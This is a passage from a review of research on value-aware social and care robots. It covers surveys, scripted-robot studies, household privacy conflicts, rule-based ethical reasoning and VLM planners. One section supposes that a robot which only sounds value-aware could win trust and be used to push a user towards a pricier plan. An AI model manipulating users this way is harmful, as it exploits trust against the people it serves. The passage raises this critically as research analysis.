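American and Chinese participants preferred the same action in three situations: moving aside in the hallway, telling only the owner at the dinner party, and asking in the grocery situation. They differed in two others. Americans preferred honesty about the outfit, while Chinese participants preferred tact. At the bathroom, Americans preferred going straight in, and Chinese participants preferred knocking.

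In the outfit scenario, Chinese participants wanted more tact for a friend (5.63) or the owner (5.40) than for a stranger (4.47), and more honesty for the stranger. The relationship made no significant difference for the Americans. A designer who moved a robot from Boston to Shanghai would therefore have to increase the weight it gives to people's feelings and also make that weight depend on who is asking.

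Li and colleagues explain the differences partly by China's strong social rules and the importance people there place on how others see them. They suggest that the allergy ratings differ because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If that is right, much of this gap, the largest in the table (1.66 against 4.21), comes from a belief about how dangerous allergies are, and people might change their ratings after hearing what a severe reaction can do. A robot that copied the ratings would then treat a factual mistake as a value.

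The comparison between countries has other weaknesses. The Chinese participants were younger on average (30.9 against 40.6 years) and a larger share were women (64% against 51%), so age and gender may account for some of the differences. The Chinese average is closer to the midpoint of the scale for seven of the ten actions in the table. That could reflect a habit of avoiding extreme answers, although this wouldn't explain why participants in the two countries preferred different actions for the outfit and the bathroom.

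People within each country also disagreed a lot. The two countries' average ratings for going straight into the bathroom differed by 0.79 points, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread, was 1.86 in the United States and 1.96 in China. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would favour going straight in more than a randomly chosen American would nearly 40% of the time. A robot that inferred its owner's wishes from nationality would often be wrong.

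### Ranking the values themselves

Li and colleagues asked people what a robot should do in particular conflicts. Ciupińska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) instead asked which kind of violation people tolerate least. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, the humanoid robot iCub described 30 domestic scenarios to participants, each involving an action that violated privacy, freedom or social norms to some degree. Participants tolerated restrictions of freedom most and breaches of social norms least, with privacy violations in between. An earlier version of the study, *From labs to living rooms*, gives the same order.

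When a person took iCub's place, the order didn't change. This suggests that people judge the action more than who performs it, so robot designers may be able to use some of the research on how people judge each other. Participants also took longer to respond to more severe violations, which Ciupińska and colleagues take as a sign of greater mental effort.

Their main conclusion, that people tend to put social norms above other principles, is harder to accept because the ranking depends on which actions represented each value. People will probably object more to a robot insulting a grandmother than to it hiding the television remote, but this doesn't show that they care more about manners than about freedom. A fair comparison would need equally severe violations, and there is no obvious common scale for measuring severity.

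Li and colleagues' results also count against a general ranking. People in both countries wanted the robot to break the keep-right rule in the hallway, and Americans strongly rejected staying silent at the dinner table to be polite. People may dislike a robot that breaks social rules for little reason but still expect it to break them when somebody could get hurt.

### What people foresee when researchers ask them

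The people in these studies responded to problems that researchers had already thought of. In *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme gave people more freedom to come up with their own ideas, in focus groups with 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29. The participants first listed tasks for robots at home, mostly cleaning and home automation. After the facilitator explained value awareness, they produced 12 designs for a value-aware robot and considered what might go wrong. Each then wrote a short imaginary review of life with the robot. Twelve of the 17 reviews were positive, and eight described coming home to find the house in order and dinner ready.

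Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so don't worry about it. Participants mostly feared that a robot would break its rules and hurt someone, often in ways familiar from science fiction. Those fears would not cover a robot that worked perfectly but told the father's manager about his therapist.

Once the facilitator prompted them, though, the participants sensibly agreed that a robot should know what to keep secret, what it must never do, and how to say things, such as when breaking bad news. One design for a completely silent, discreet robot changed because bystanders ought to know that it is there. These answers warrant some caution because the facilitator had introduced value awareness with the example of a robot that knows what it may tell guests. The participants were also few and young, and none of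 them was likely to need daily care.

People can also answer differently when a question is more concrete. In an earlier survey about social robots in general, Christoph Lutz and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux found no significant relationship between people's privacy concerns and their willingness to use a robot. For *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (2021), they instead described a specific robot, a fictional companion called MIMO, and gave 292 people in the United States one of two descriptions. MIMO had the same functions in both. In the low-risk version, it complied with privacy law, had protective default settings and stored data locally and securely. In the high-risk version, it broke privacy law, was switched on by default, ran extra analyses of people's voices and had weaker security.

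Willingness to use the high-risk version was 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for factors such as education and trust in the robot. The full effect may well be larger, because reading that MIMO breaks the law probably lowers trust, and adjusting for trust removes that part of the effect. The two versions differed in many ways, so the study can't show which feature put people off. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux point out that real buyers will rarely get such a clear summary of the risks.

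People may also misunderstand what a robot can do. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux describe earlier interviews about Snackbot, a workplace robot, in which most participants didn't understand what data it collected. They confused what it sensed with what it could infer, and some didn't realise it could sense objects behind it. Someone who believes a robot sees only what its face is pointing at may agree to have it in the bedroom as long as it faces the wall.

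So designers who ask Kim whether she is worried about Lily's values will probably learn very little. They would do better to explain what Lily can sense and then ask about a particular event, such as her son asking Lily whether Kim has been crying. Even then, her answer may not hold in other circumstances. Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) stress that moral reasoning depends on the social setting and the situation, and note that abstract dilemmas may produce more utilitarian answers, which judge an action by its overall consequences. Kim might accept a report to John in principle but resent it on the evening it happens, so the designers should ask her again after some weeks of use.

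### Robots that only sound value-aware

If people can't easily foresee value conflicts, they may judge a robot by how it talks. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* with two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. They scripted everything both robots said. When the robots described pictures, one linked what it saw to human life. For example, it said of a picture about parenthood, "I believe it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you." The other commented only on how a picture looked, for instance by praising its pastel colours.

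Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University took part. In the main task, they chose which of two words better described a set of images, heard each robot's choice and could then change their own. The experimenters had used an online survey to pick 21 sets for which both words fitted about equally well, so neither was clearly correct.

At the end, the participants read a definition of value awareness and said which robot had more of it. Fourteen of the 17 (82.4%) picked the one with the value-aware script. Participants also rated that robot higher for loyalty, with an average of 4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale. The gap totals only eight points across the 17 people, which seems too small for the very strong statistical significance that Pusceddu and colleagues report, though the difference may still be real. Both robots received the same rating for care, even though one had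 spoken warmly about being looked after.

The value-aware script didn't make a robot noticeably more persuasive. The percentages in the paper imply the following numbers of trials.

| Robots that disagreed with the participant | Trials | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the value-aware one | 106 | 3 (2.83%) |
| Only the other one | 98 | 1 (1.02%) |
| Both | 66 | 15 (22.73%) |

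People looked slightly more at the value-aware robot while it was describing a picture, but this may only be because its description was more interesting. They changed their answers because the two robots agreed with each other and disagreed with them. The statistical tests treated every trial as independent, although one or two easily swayed people could have made most of the 15 changes. The experiment also had no comparison group with human partners, and the only thing at stake was how some pictures were labelled.

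The study makes the first step of that danger plausible, though it doesn't show that appearing value-aware gives a robot influence. A few scripted sentences convinced most participants that one robot understood values better than the other, when neither could recognise a value at all. If people also see such a robot as loyal, they may trust it more over months at home than they did in 20 minutes in a laboratory. Pusceddu and colleagues cite separate work suggesting that people accept a robot's decisions more readily when they believe it can choose in line with their values. A company could use that belief to sell things. For example, Lily might talk to Kim about the importance of family and then recommend a more expensive video-calling plan.

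They also suggest that a robot might help by raising a doubt, making someone pause before replying to a fraudulent email, because people tended to take longer to confirm an answer when both robots disagreed with it.

User ratings are a poor test of whether a robot takes values into account, because robots can earn good ratings in very different ways. In *CONFIDANT* (2022), people rated a robot with and without a privacy controller, software that governs how it handles private matters in conversation. With the controller, the average rating for following privacy norms rose from 1.70 to 3.66, and trust in the robot also rose. These better ratings had some basis, because the robot's conduct had changed. In Ghent, the difference was a script about pictures. A buyer who saw only that people found a robot more loyal or trustworthy couldn't tell which kind of difference lay behind the ratings.

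### When one household disagrees

Family members disagree about what a home robot should do, particularly about privacy, and studies of strangers can't settle those disagreements. Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Snitches Get Unplugged* that adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots are "relationally situated", meaning that they depend on the relationships involved. A teenager may not mind if the robot tells her brother about a detention but be furious if it tells her father. A single setting for "share school information with family" wouldn't let her allow one and prevent the other.

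*Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with six families. Parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with a robot collecting and sharing information, and this varied with the use. In some scenarios, the parents adopted their child's decision. Six families are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that talking about a case can change a parent's view, a change that separate questionnaires would miss.

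One of Abbo and Belpaeme's participants suggested that a robot given conflicting orders should ask why. In this participant's example, one person tells the robot to clear the table and another tells it not to. When the robot asks, the second person explains that he wants another glass of water. The two people have no deep disagreement, and the robot only lacked a fact. Other groups wanted the robot to freeze or to choose the least harmful action. Freezing favours the second person, because it leaves the table uncleared, as he asked.

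In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social intelligence in robots, a robot fails if it simply acts on one of two conflicting requests. To pass, it has to name the people affected or the rule at stake, and then suggest a compromise, suggest an order for handling the requests, or refuse. This requirement makes sense for most household requests, but naming the people affected can itself reveal a secret. If a father asks what his daughter has been saying and the robot replies that she wouldn't want him to know, he learns that she has something to hide.

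Sometimes talking doesn't resolve the conflict, and the robot needs to know whose wish to follow, at least until someone with authority decides. Suppose the father, who bought the robot, wants a nightly summary of what his 15-year-old daughter tells it. Her mother and grandfather agree with him, and she objects. Under majority rule, he gets the summary by three votes to one. Everyone's vote counts equally even though only the daughter's confidences are at stake, so she would lose every vote about her own privacy when the adults agreed.

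Majority voting may also fail to produce an answer. Suppose the three adults' opinions differ from before, and the robot can report everything, only dangers, or nothing. The father prefers these options in that order. The mother prefers only dangers, then nothing, then everything. The grandfather wants nothing reported, but if the robot reports at all, he would rather it reported everything, so that nobody has to wonder what it left out. Two of the three then prefer everything to only dangers, two prefer only dangers to nothing, and two prefer nothing to everything, so a majority would prefer a different option whichever one the robot picks.

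Putting the owner first avoids this problem, and people seem to like the idea. Nine of the 12 focus groups in Abbo and Belpaeme's study wanted an owner or administrator in charge. In Li and colleagues' accident scenario, participants rated providing evidence only on the owner's instruction at 5.40, and always telling the truth at 4.71. But these participants were imagining that they owned the robot, and the focus groups were designing robots of their own. People who imagined being the injured pedestrian, or the daughter, might have answered differently. Under this rule, the father gets his summary because he paid for the robot, which has nothing to do with whether he should hear what his daughter said. The rule can do more damage in a care home, where the owner is often the operator. If the centre owns Lily, the company's wishes come before Kim's, even about who sees her undressed.

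A rule that puts the most affected person first lets the daughter decide whether the robot may repeat what she tells it in confidence, which is usually right. But if she tells the robot that she has secretly stopped taking her epilepsy tablets, the rule also lets her forbid the one disclosure that might protect her, because she is the person most affected whether or not the robot speaks. The robot also has to work out who is most affected, and it may wrongly choose the person who complains loudest.

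The rule can also harm several people to benefit one. Suppose the grandfather hates having the robot in the kitchen, a loss of 0.5 for him on the scale used for Anna's pills, while four other people in the house each gain 0.4 from its help there. He is the most affected, so under the rule the robot must stay out of the kitchen. The others together then lose 1.6, more than three times what he gains.

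## How can explicit rules and value weights be made to depend on the situation?

Once a household has decided whose wishes count, somebody has to put that decision in a form a program can apply. The additive score for Anna's pills only recorded such decisions, because a designer had to choose new numbers for each kind of afternoon. Researchers have designed systems that calculate the numbers, or select the norm that applies, from facts about the situation. People write down the values or norms beforehand, and the software applies them in steps a person can follow. Little of this work had reached the market when Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) examined commercial elder-care robots and found no evidence of ethical reasoning.

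### Ranking actions by duties

Ross thought no general rule could settle which of several competing duties takes priority. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have tried to learn such a rule from ethicists' verdicts and to run a robot on it. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes one version in simulation and another on a real Nao, a humanoid robot about the size of a toddler.

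In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018), the robot decides by first reducing its sensor data and initial instructions to ten yes-or-no facts. These cover the battery (low, fully charged), the medication (time for a reminder, reminder given, medication refused), the patient's activity (no interaction, immobile for a long time, engaged by the robot) and warnings (given, ignored).

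A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about these facts, then rates each of six possible actions on seven duties. The ratings are whole numbers from −2 (violates the duty a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot). The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect the patient's autonomy and prevent long immobility. The robot then uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, and carries out the highest-ranked one.

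*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) contains ratings that fit the moment when a pill is due. The other three duties score zero for every action.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good to patient | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn that an overseer will be told | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
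| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to position and look for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses, and one action ranks above another if it satisfies at least one of them. Each clause sets the minimum lead the action must have over the other on every duty, and a negative minimum lets it trail by up to that amount. The clause that matters here requires the action to lead by at least 1 on commitments and not to trail on harm or immobility. The action may trail by up to 3 on readiness and 2 on good to the patient.

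Reminding scores 2 higher than looking for tasks on commitments, 2 lower on good to the patient, and the same on everything else, so the clause ranks reminding higher. The same clause ranks reminding above the other four actions, and no clause ranks any of them above reminding, so the robot reminds Anna.

If she refuses the pill, reminding her again violates the duty to honour commitments (−1) instead of satisfying it (1). In Dancy's terms, the same duty that counted in favour of reminding her now counts against it. Warning Anna now scores 1 on minimising harm, while charging scores −1, so a clause about harm ranks warning first. Notifying the overseer prevents just as much harm but violates her autonomy more (−2, compared with −1 for warning), so it ranks second.

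Unlike a weighted sum, the principle has a clause about harm that requires a lead of only 1 on that duty and sets no limit on how much readiness or autonomy an action may sacrifice. Neither battery charge nor Anna's autonomy can therefore make up for a harm. This avoids the problem of small gains adding up, but it also means that if notifying the overseer prevented one degree more harm than warning Anna, the robot would report her without a warning. Many people would object to this, and because they can read the clause, they can object before the robot arrives.

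The clauses can also conflict. If Anna has sat still all afternoon and has also refused her pill, one action might be one degree better at preventing immobility and another one degree better at preventing harm, with the two otherwise equal. One clause then ranks the first action higher, and another clause ranks the second higher. Liao and colleagues treat the principle as giving no ethical reason to prefer either action, so the software has to break the tie some other way.

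The bigger problem for Anna is that the robot can't take her neighbour's visit into account, because none of the ten facts records a visitor and none of the seven duties concerns privacy. It therefore treats Monday and Tuesday the same and speaks aloud on both days.

### Learning the principle from verdicts

A team could add the missing fact and duty, but it would first have to notice the gap. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps with this. Ethicists give the program cases with two possible actions. For each case, they specify how far each action satisfies or violates the relevant duties, and which action is better. The program starts from a principle that accepts every ranking. It then raises the minimums, and adds clauses where necessary, until the principle accepts all the ethicists' rankings and none of the reverse ones. The paper's example is a car that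 may take control from its driver, but Anna's reminders would work equally well.

The numbers in this example are invented. On Monday, speaking does Anna one degree more good than waiting, and the ethicists prefer speaking. On Tuesday, speaking again does one degree more good, but they prefer waiting. The program reports a contradiction because the two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts. The ethicists have to change a verdict or name a difference between the cases. They name privacy, which waiting protects one degree better on Tuesday. The team can find a missing value this way before the robot embarrasses anyone, but this depends on someone thinking to enter Tuesday's case.

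Two clauses now fit both verdicts. An action ranks higher if it does at least as well on both duties, or if it does at least one degree better on privacy. The second clause is too loose because it doesn't limit how much good Anna gives up. When she needs her heart pill immediately, speaking might do her four degrees more good, but waiting would still rank higher.

Adding a third verdict, on the urgent case, corrects this. The privacy clause now applies only when the action gives up at most three degrees of good, and a new clause favours any action that does at least two degrees more good. For a fairly urgent pill, worth two or three degrees, both clauses apply and contradict each other, so the ethicists have to judge that case too. Anderson and Anderson rightly call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional.

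They also tested the program's principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The test was not fully independent, because 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from and one of the five was the project's own ethicist. If that ethicist agreed every time, the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The test also used written dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether a robot would rate its actions correctly in someone's home.

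The method depends on ethicists agreeing. Anderson and Anderson expect them to agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, and they think machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. The survey by Li and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that ethicists will agree, since American and Chinese participants preferred different actions at the bathroom door. Those participants weren't ethicists, though, and ethicists might come to agree after discussion. But saying nothing is also a choice, so a robot in Anna's kitchen can't avoid making a decision at four o'clock, even if ethicists disagree about what it should do.

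### Answering "why did you do that?"

A ranking from a set of clauses doesn't yet give Anna an explanation she could use. Liao and colleagues turn the decision into a set of arguments that attack each other. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour. When a clause ranks one action above another, the argument for the higher action attacks the argument for the lower one. Once the pill has been refused, nothing attacks the argument for warning Anna, so it stands.

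If somebody asks why the robot didn't charge its battery instead, the system can cite the attack that defeated charging. Warning satisfied the duty to minimise harm, which the principle puts above readiness even with some loss of autonomy. Warning and charging did equally badly on the duty to do the patient good, so the explanation omits that duty. The explanation uses the same clause that ranked the actions, unlike one that a language model produces afterwards. It doesn't cite the cases the clause came from; Liao and colleagues leave that for later work.

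They treat doubtful facts the same way. In their example, the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. A rule makes "fully charged" count against "low" only if the battery is working normally. The robot has detected a fault, so it accepts that the battery is low. A similar rule could help when Anna's robot hears a second voice but its camera shows only Anna. The voice would count as evidence of a visitor unless the television was on. Somebody would have to write that rule, and another for when the daughter is on speakerphone.

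### Agents with beliefs, goals and norms

The eldercare robot chooses one action at a time. Many robots instead follow plans with several steps, and a common way to program them is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. The software separately stores what it treats as true (beliefs), its goals (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). In Anna's case, the belief might be that it is four o'clock, the desire that she takes her pill, and the intention to go to the kitchen and remind her. A new belief can make the robot drop or change a plan.

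Ribino and Lodato, of the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, add social norms to such a robot. The top layer of their three-layer system describes the situation, the robot's goals and abilities, and the norms, all in a programming language for BDI agents. The middle layer reasons over these descriptions to produce a list of tasks, which ordinary program modules in the bottom layer carry out. The system represents a value such as politeness as a "qualitative goal", which has no clear point of completion. The robot pursues it by taking the actions that norms describe as desirable.

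In their example, a robot has to collect a packet from a post office and has three norms: to greet people, to apologise if it bumps into someone, and to give up its seat to an elderly person. It bumps into someone on the way, so it adds an apology to its plan. At the post office it sits down on a chair, and when an elderly person comes in, it changes the plan again and gives up the chair. Context takes the form of events that trigger norms, and the programmers have to write both the norms and the triggers.

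The three norms never conflict, so the example doesn't show how the robot would choose if they did. At Anna's, "give reminders on time" and "don't discuss health in front of visitors" would both apply on Tuesday, and stating that both are desirable doesn't settle which one the robot should follow. Ribino and Lodato present the post office as an illustration and report no trial with a robot.

Their design also lets the robot ignore a norm that nobody expects it to follow. This makes sense for greetings in a place where people don't greet strangers, but it could cause trouble in a care home. A resident with dementia may no longer expect anyone to knock before entering, and the robot should knock anyway.

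Norms can also depend on a person's role and on the place. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) uses the example of Mohammed, a care-home resident who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. Asking for a knife is acceptable in the kitchen or dining room but may be dangerous elsewhere, and fetching an item that belongs to another resident would violate that person's privacy. When the robot refuses, it should give the reason and suggest an alternative if it can. That advice needs an exception for cases where the reason would reveal private information. If Mohammed asks for his neighbour's medical file, saying "I can't bring you that" is better than describing what the file contains.

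### Choosing plans by values

A BDI robot often has several plans for the same goal. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues write that programmers usually decide beforehand which plan the robot will use, for example by the order of the plans in a file or by a fixed criterion such as saving time. They think this works for a robot with one narrow task, but not for an elderly person's companion, which has to respect its user's freedom of choice and also follow a doctor's care plan.

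Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, propose a BDI agent that selects plans by values. They argue that such an agent should understand which values its user puts first and be able to explain its decisions in terms of those values. If Anna wants dinner, the robot might order the pizza she likes, offer to order something with less salt, or heat up the soup in the fridge. All three plans achieve the goal of feeding her, and they differ mainly in how they serve her pleasure, health and freedom.

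Dignum and colleagues, who also use a pizza example, point out that the same values can require different behaviour at different stages of one task. A customer should be free to decide whether to order a pizza, but not how much to pay for it, because the price tag and the norms of shopping determine that. A single setting for "respect for autonomy" would therefore be too crude, and the designer has to specify which decisions within a task belong to the user. Dignum and colleagues want the robot to be able to reason about whether Anna's health should ever come before her free will, but they don't answer that question themselves.

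### Checking the rules before the robot uses them

Explicit rules can be tested far more thoroughly than a robot's behaviour in a home. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, some of which can't occur, such as a battery that is both low and full. Six actions give 15 pairs to compare in each combination, so a computer can work through all 15,360 comparisons in moments. A care home could find out for certain whether any combination makes the robot notify an overseer about a patient who hasn't ignored a warning. Twenty more facts would bring the number of combinations to over a billion. Checking them one by one would be slow, and engineers would need cleverer methods.

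Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues apply such methods to BDI agents. They give each agent an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how serious it is to break them, and the agent picks the available plan with the least serious violations. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program within a defined model, can then confirm that the agent never chooses a worse plan when it has a better one.

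A policy of this kind would resolve the deadlock at Anna's when the pill is urgent, the neighbour is there and the wristband is charging. If the policy ranks preventing serious harm above avoiding disclosure, the robot speaks up about the pill but keeps quiet about the vitamin tablet, because no serious harm is likely there. People choose the ranking, and the proof doesn't show that it is a good one.

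The proof also does not cover sensor errors. Engineers might prove that the robot never mentions an ordinary pill aloud when it detects that Anna has a visitor. But if its sensor misses one visitor in five, the robot will still mention the pill in front of the neighbour on about one visit in five, even though it follows its policy perfectly.

### Norms that a setting switches on

Writing a separate trigger for every norm is slow, and people don't seem to need such triggers. Someone who walks into a library lowers their voice, puts their phone away and doesn't eat, without going through a list. In a 2017 chapter that Ribino and Lodato cite, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and Joseph Austerweil propose that people's norms form a structured system, and that the setting activates the ones that apply. They also think people keep updating these norms, and that robots will need the same abilities.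 In related experiments, Malle and his colleagues have shown people pictures of everyday places and asked what one should or shouldn't do there. Engineers could use such answers to give a robot a set of norms for each kind of place.

This would partly solve the relevance problem. If Anna's robot recognised the situation as "a neighbour visiting for coffee", it could activate a few norms about greeting, interrupting and discussing health, and ignore other norms and irrelevant details such as the brown shoelaces.

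It would also make the robot's choices depend on recognising the right setting. If the neighbour comes to help with the pills and stays for coffee, the situation is both a social visit and a care appointment, and the two sets of norms conflict over reminders. The robot needs a way to combine them, such as applying the care norms only to matters concerning the pills. Survey answers also share a weakness with contextual integrity, since they record existing norms, including bad ones.

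### Deciding what to tell whom

VALAWAI's planned discretion robot combines several of these ideas. Abbo and Belpaeme divide its software into three levels, which communicate through the open-source Robot Operating System. Components at the lowest level, C0, handle sensors and movement. Those at C1 combine information and control what the robot does, and those at C2 supervise the rest. Abbo and Belpaeme intend to take many of the C0 and C1 components from other researchers and write their own for detecting preferences and reasoning about values.

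When the father's manager asks how he has been, C0 would detect the manager's speech and face. C1 would work out who is asking and what the robot has on record. Before the robot answers, a C2 component would check the planned reply against the values in its memory, then pass, soften or block it. VALAWAI suggests using a Furhat robot head, so the robot could also respond by nodding or closing its eyes. These gestures need care too, because a nod in answer to "Is he ill?" would reveal as much as saying yes.

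The first version would handle single requests and answers. Later versions would hold open conversations, which are much harder to keep discreet. A manager could ask whether the father is free on Thursday afternoons, then whether he drives there, then whether the place is near the clinic. Each answer may pass the check by itself, but together they give the secret away, so the check on each reply would have to take the earlier replies into account.

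People would have to supply the list of values, the relationships in the home and at least some rules about what is confidential. The plan leaves open how C2 should choose when discretion conflicts with another value, such as honesty towards the father's wife. Abbo and Belpaeme are considering a formal model as an alternative to language models, and they cite work by Carles Sierra and colleagues for it. That model measures how well a norm serves a value. Each step that can happen under the norm is rated by how much better or worse it leaves the world by the standard of that value, and the ratings are averaged.

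To apply this to the father, suppose 20 people ask about him in a year. Nineteen already know about the therapist, and the last is his manager. Under the norm "answer everyone fully", 19 answers leave his privacy unchanged (0) and one damages it badly (−1), for an average of −0.05. The norm "answer nobody" scores 0. The difference looks tiny, but the one bad answer could lose him his promotion, so a designer should also look at the worst step. The average also compares norms over a whole year, so the robot can't use it to decide what to say to the person at the door. For that, the norm has to distinguish between people who already know and people who don't.

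VALAWAI's plan and Abbo and Belpaeme's paper both describe future work, and neither reports a trial in which a robot kept or revealed a secret. Abbo and Belpaeme plan to test the architecture with a limited set of values, in user studies with people from varied backgrounds. Those studies would focus on user experience, so they would need a separate measure of what the robot disclosed and to whom.

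### Situations nobody described

All these systems can respond only to what is on their lists. The eldercare robot works from ten facts and the post-office robot from three norms. If Anna's neighbour arrives in tears, the first robot will remind Anna about her pill and the second might say hello, but neither will respond to the neighbour's distress. Dignum and colleagues suggest two ways to handle some of these situations outside the robot's own reasoning. A person can supervise or decide, which requires the robot to detect that it can't resolve the situation and pass on enough information. Or people can arrange the surroundings so that the dilemma never comes up, as factories do. A home can't be arranged like a factory, but Anna's family could keep the pills and the wristband charger in her bedroom, where visitors don't go.

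In the Delft master's thesis *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics*, Olson (2025) proposes letting the robot change how it decides. Olson objects that a weighted sum assumes a robot knows all its options and all the relevant facts, and can combine its values into one number. He instead proposes a toolbox of small components. Some assess the options by particular facts, others combine the assessments and rank the options, and a stopping rule either accepts a choice or starts another round. An automated theorem prover, software that searches for logical proofs, assembles the components into a complete strategy.

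A strategy for Anna's reminders could have just two steps. The robot first checks whether the pill is urgent, and speaks if it is. If it isn't, the robot checks whether she has company, and uses the wristband if she does and speaks if she doesn't. This is quicker than computing a score, needs no weights and is easy to explain to her family. But it works only if those two checks are the right ones, and the robot also needs some way to pick a strategy, which raises the same problem one level up. Olson replies that a good enough guess will do for that choice. He demonstrates three strategies in simulation, with a domestic robot searching an apartment for a book. A poor guess in that task wastes some time, while a poor guess about Anna's reminders could reveal her illness.

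*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a medication-reminding robot that has explicit rules but can bend them. The designers asked a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care to judge a collection of cases, recording whether the behaviour in each was acceptable and the intention behind it. They also gave the robot a "character", which consists of the weights it puts on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and its willingness to take risks. The robot may bend a rule only if doing so fits its character and the recorded cases support it. It logs which cases influenced the decision and how similar they were to the present one.

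For example, a rule might require the robot to repeat a reminder every ten minutes until the resident takes her pill. If she is on the phone and the pill can wait, a similar case could justify leaving her alone. A care home could give the robot different characters for different residents, and staff could look up the case behind any exception. But the cases contain one expert's opinions, and the robot measures similarity only by the features people chose to record. If those features leave out visitors, the robot can treat a case in which the resident was alone as a perfect match when a neighbour is visiting.

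## Can vision-language models choose well when values conflict?

A robot that works from a fixed list of facts can't respond to Anna's neighbour in tears if crying isn't on the list. A vision-language model (VLM) instead takes in the whole camera image and a written description of the task, and its training data include many scenes of people responding to someone crying. Robot researchers therefore increasingly use VLMs as high-level planners, which decide what the robot does next and leave the movements to other software. They hope these planners will handle situations nobody wrote rules for.

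### From a picture to an action

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) explain in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors* how LLaVA, a family of open VLMs, handles a picture. One network turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe its content. A trained step then converts these into the kind of numbers the language model uses for words, so the picture becomes part of the prompt.

The model's output still has to become an action. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a common method called SayCan. Programmers list the actions the robot can perform, each with a short description. The language model calculates how probable it is that each description would come next after the prompt, and SayCan multiplies this by the chance that the robot can carry out the action:

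score(action) = p(description | prompt) × p(success | state of the robot)

Suppose the prompt describes a scene in which it is four o'clock, Anna's pill is due and a neighbour is having coffee with her. With invented numbers, the model might give "remind Anna aloud" a probability of 0.50, "send a message to her wristband" 0.35 and "wait" 0.15. Multiplying these by chances of success of 0.95, 0.90 and 1 gives scores of 0.475, 0.315 and 0.15, so the robot speaks. If the prompt also included the fact that the neighbour doesn't know about the pills, the probabilities might change to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The wristband message would then have the highest score, 0.54, and the robot would send it.

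This program has no line about privacy. The added sentence changes the choice only by changing which words are likely to come next, and likely words may not describe the right action. Anna's family also has no clause to read and object to beforehand. Some newer planners skip the probabilities and name an option from the list, but the family can't inspect those choices in advance either.

### Noticing what is at stake

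A planner can't weigh the crying neighbour's distress against anything else if it fails to detect her. Abbo and Belpaeme tested what VLMs detect in 12 computer-generated pictures of life at home. They designed ten to involve values and two as controls, such as a cat asleep in the sun. Fourteen researchers and professors named the relevant element in each picture, if they saw one. Five models from May 2024 then answered a similar question three times per picture, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the people's most common answer.

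The largest LLaVA did best, matching in 42% of its answers, while GPT-4o matched in 33%. The differences between the five models were not statistically significant. In one glaring failure, a model shown a man crouched in the shower, crying, gave an answer about the importance of keeping the bathroom clean.

The people's answers are a weak standard, though. For a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, only five of the 14 people gave the answer that counted as correct. For a picture of a woman who had slipped on a bathroom floor, most people only pointed to the woman, while most models expressed concern for her health. Abbo and Belpaeme judge that the models were more aware than the people in 16% of the mismatches and rightly found nothing remarkable in a control picture in another 14%. Counting those answers as successes would raise the five models' average from about 32% to about 52%. The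 prompt was only about what "needs attention", so a question about values might also have produced better answers.

### What the models choose by default

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests how vision-language models choose when values conflict. Its dataset, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions, an average of nearly seven per scene. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could clean the floor before someone slips or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

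For each scene, the model gets an image from the robot's viewpoint, the robot's task, the decision point and any background facts it needs. The background matters because it's often unclear from an action alone which value it serves. Someone who switches off a light may want to save energy, or may want a baby outside the picture to fall asleep.

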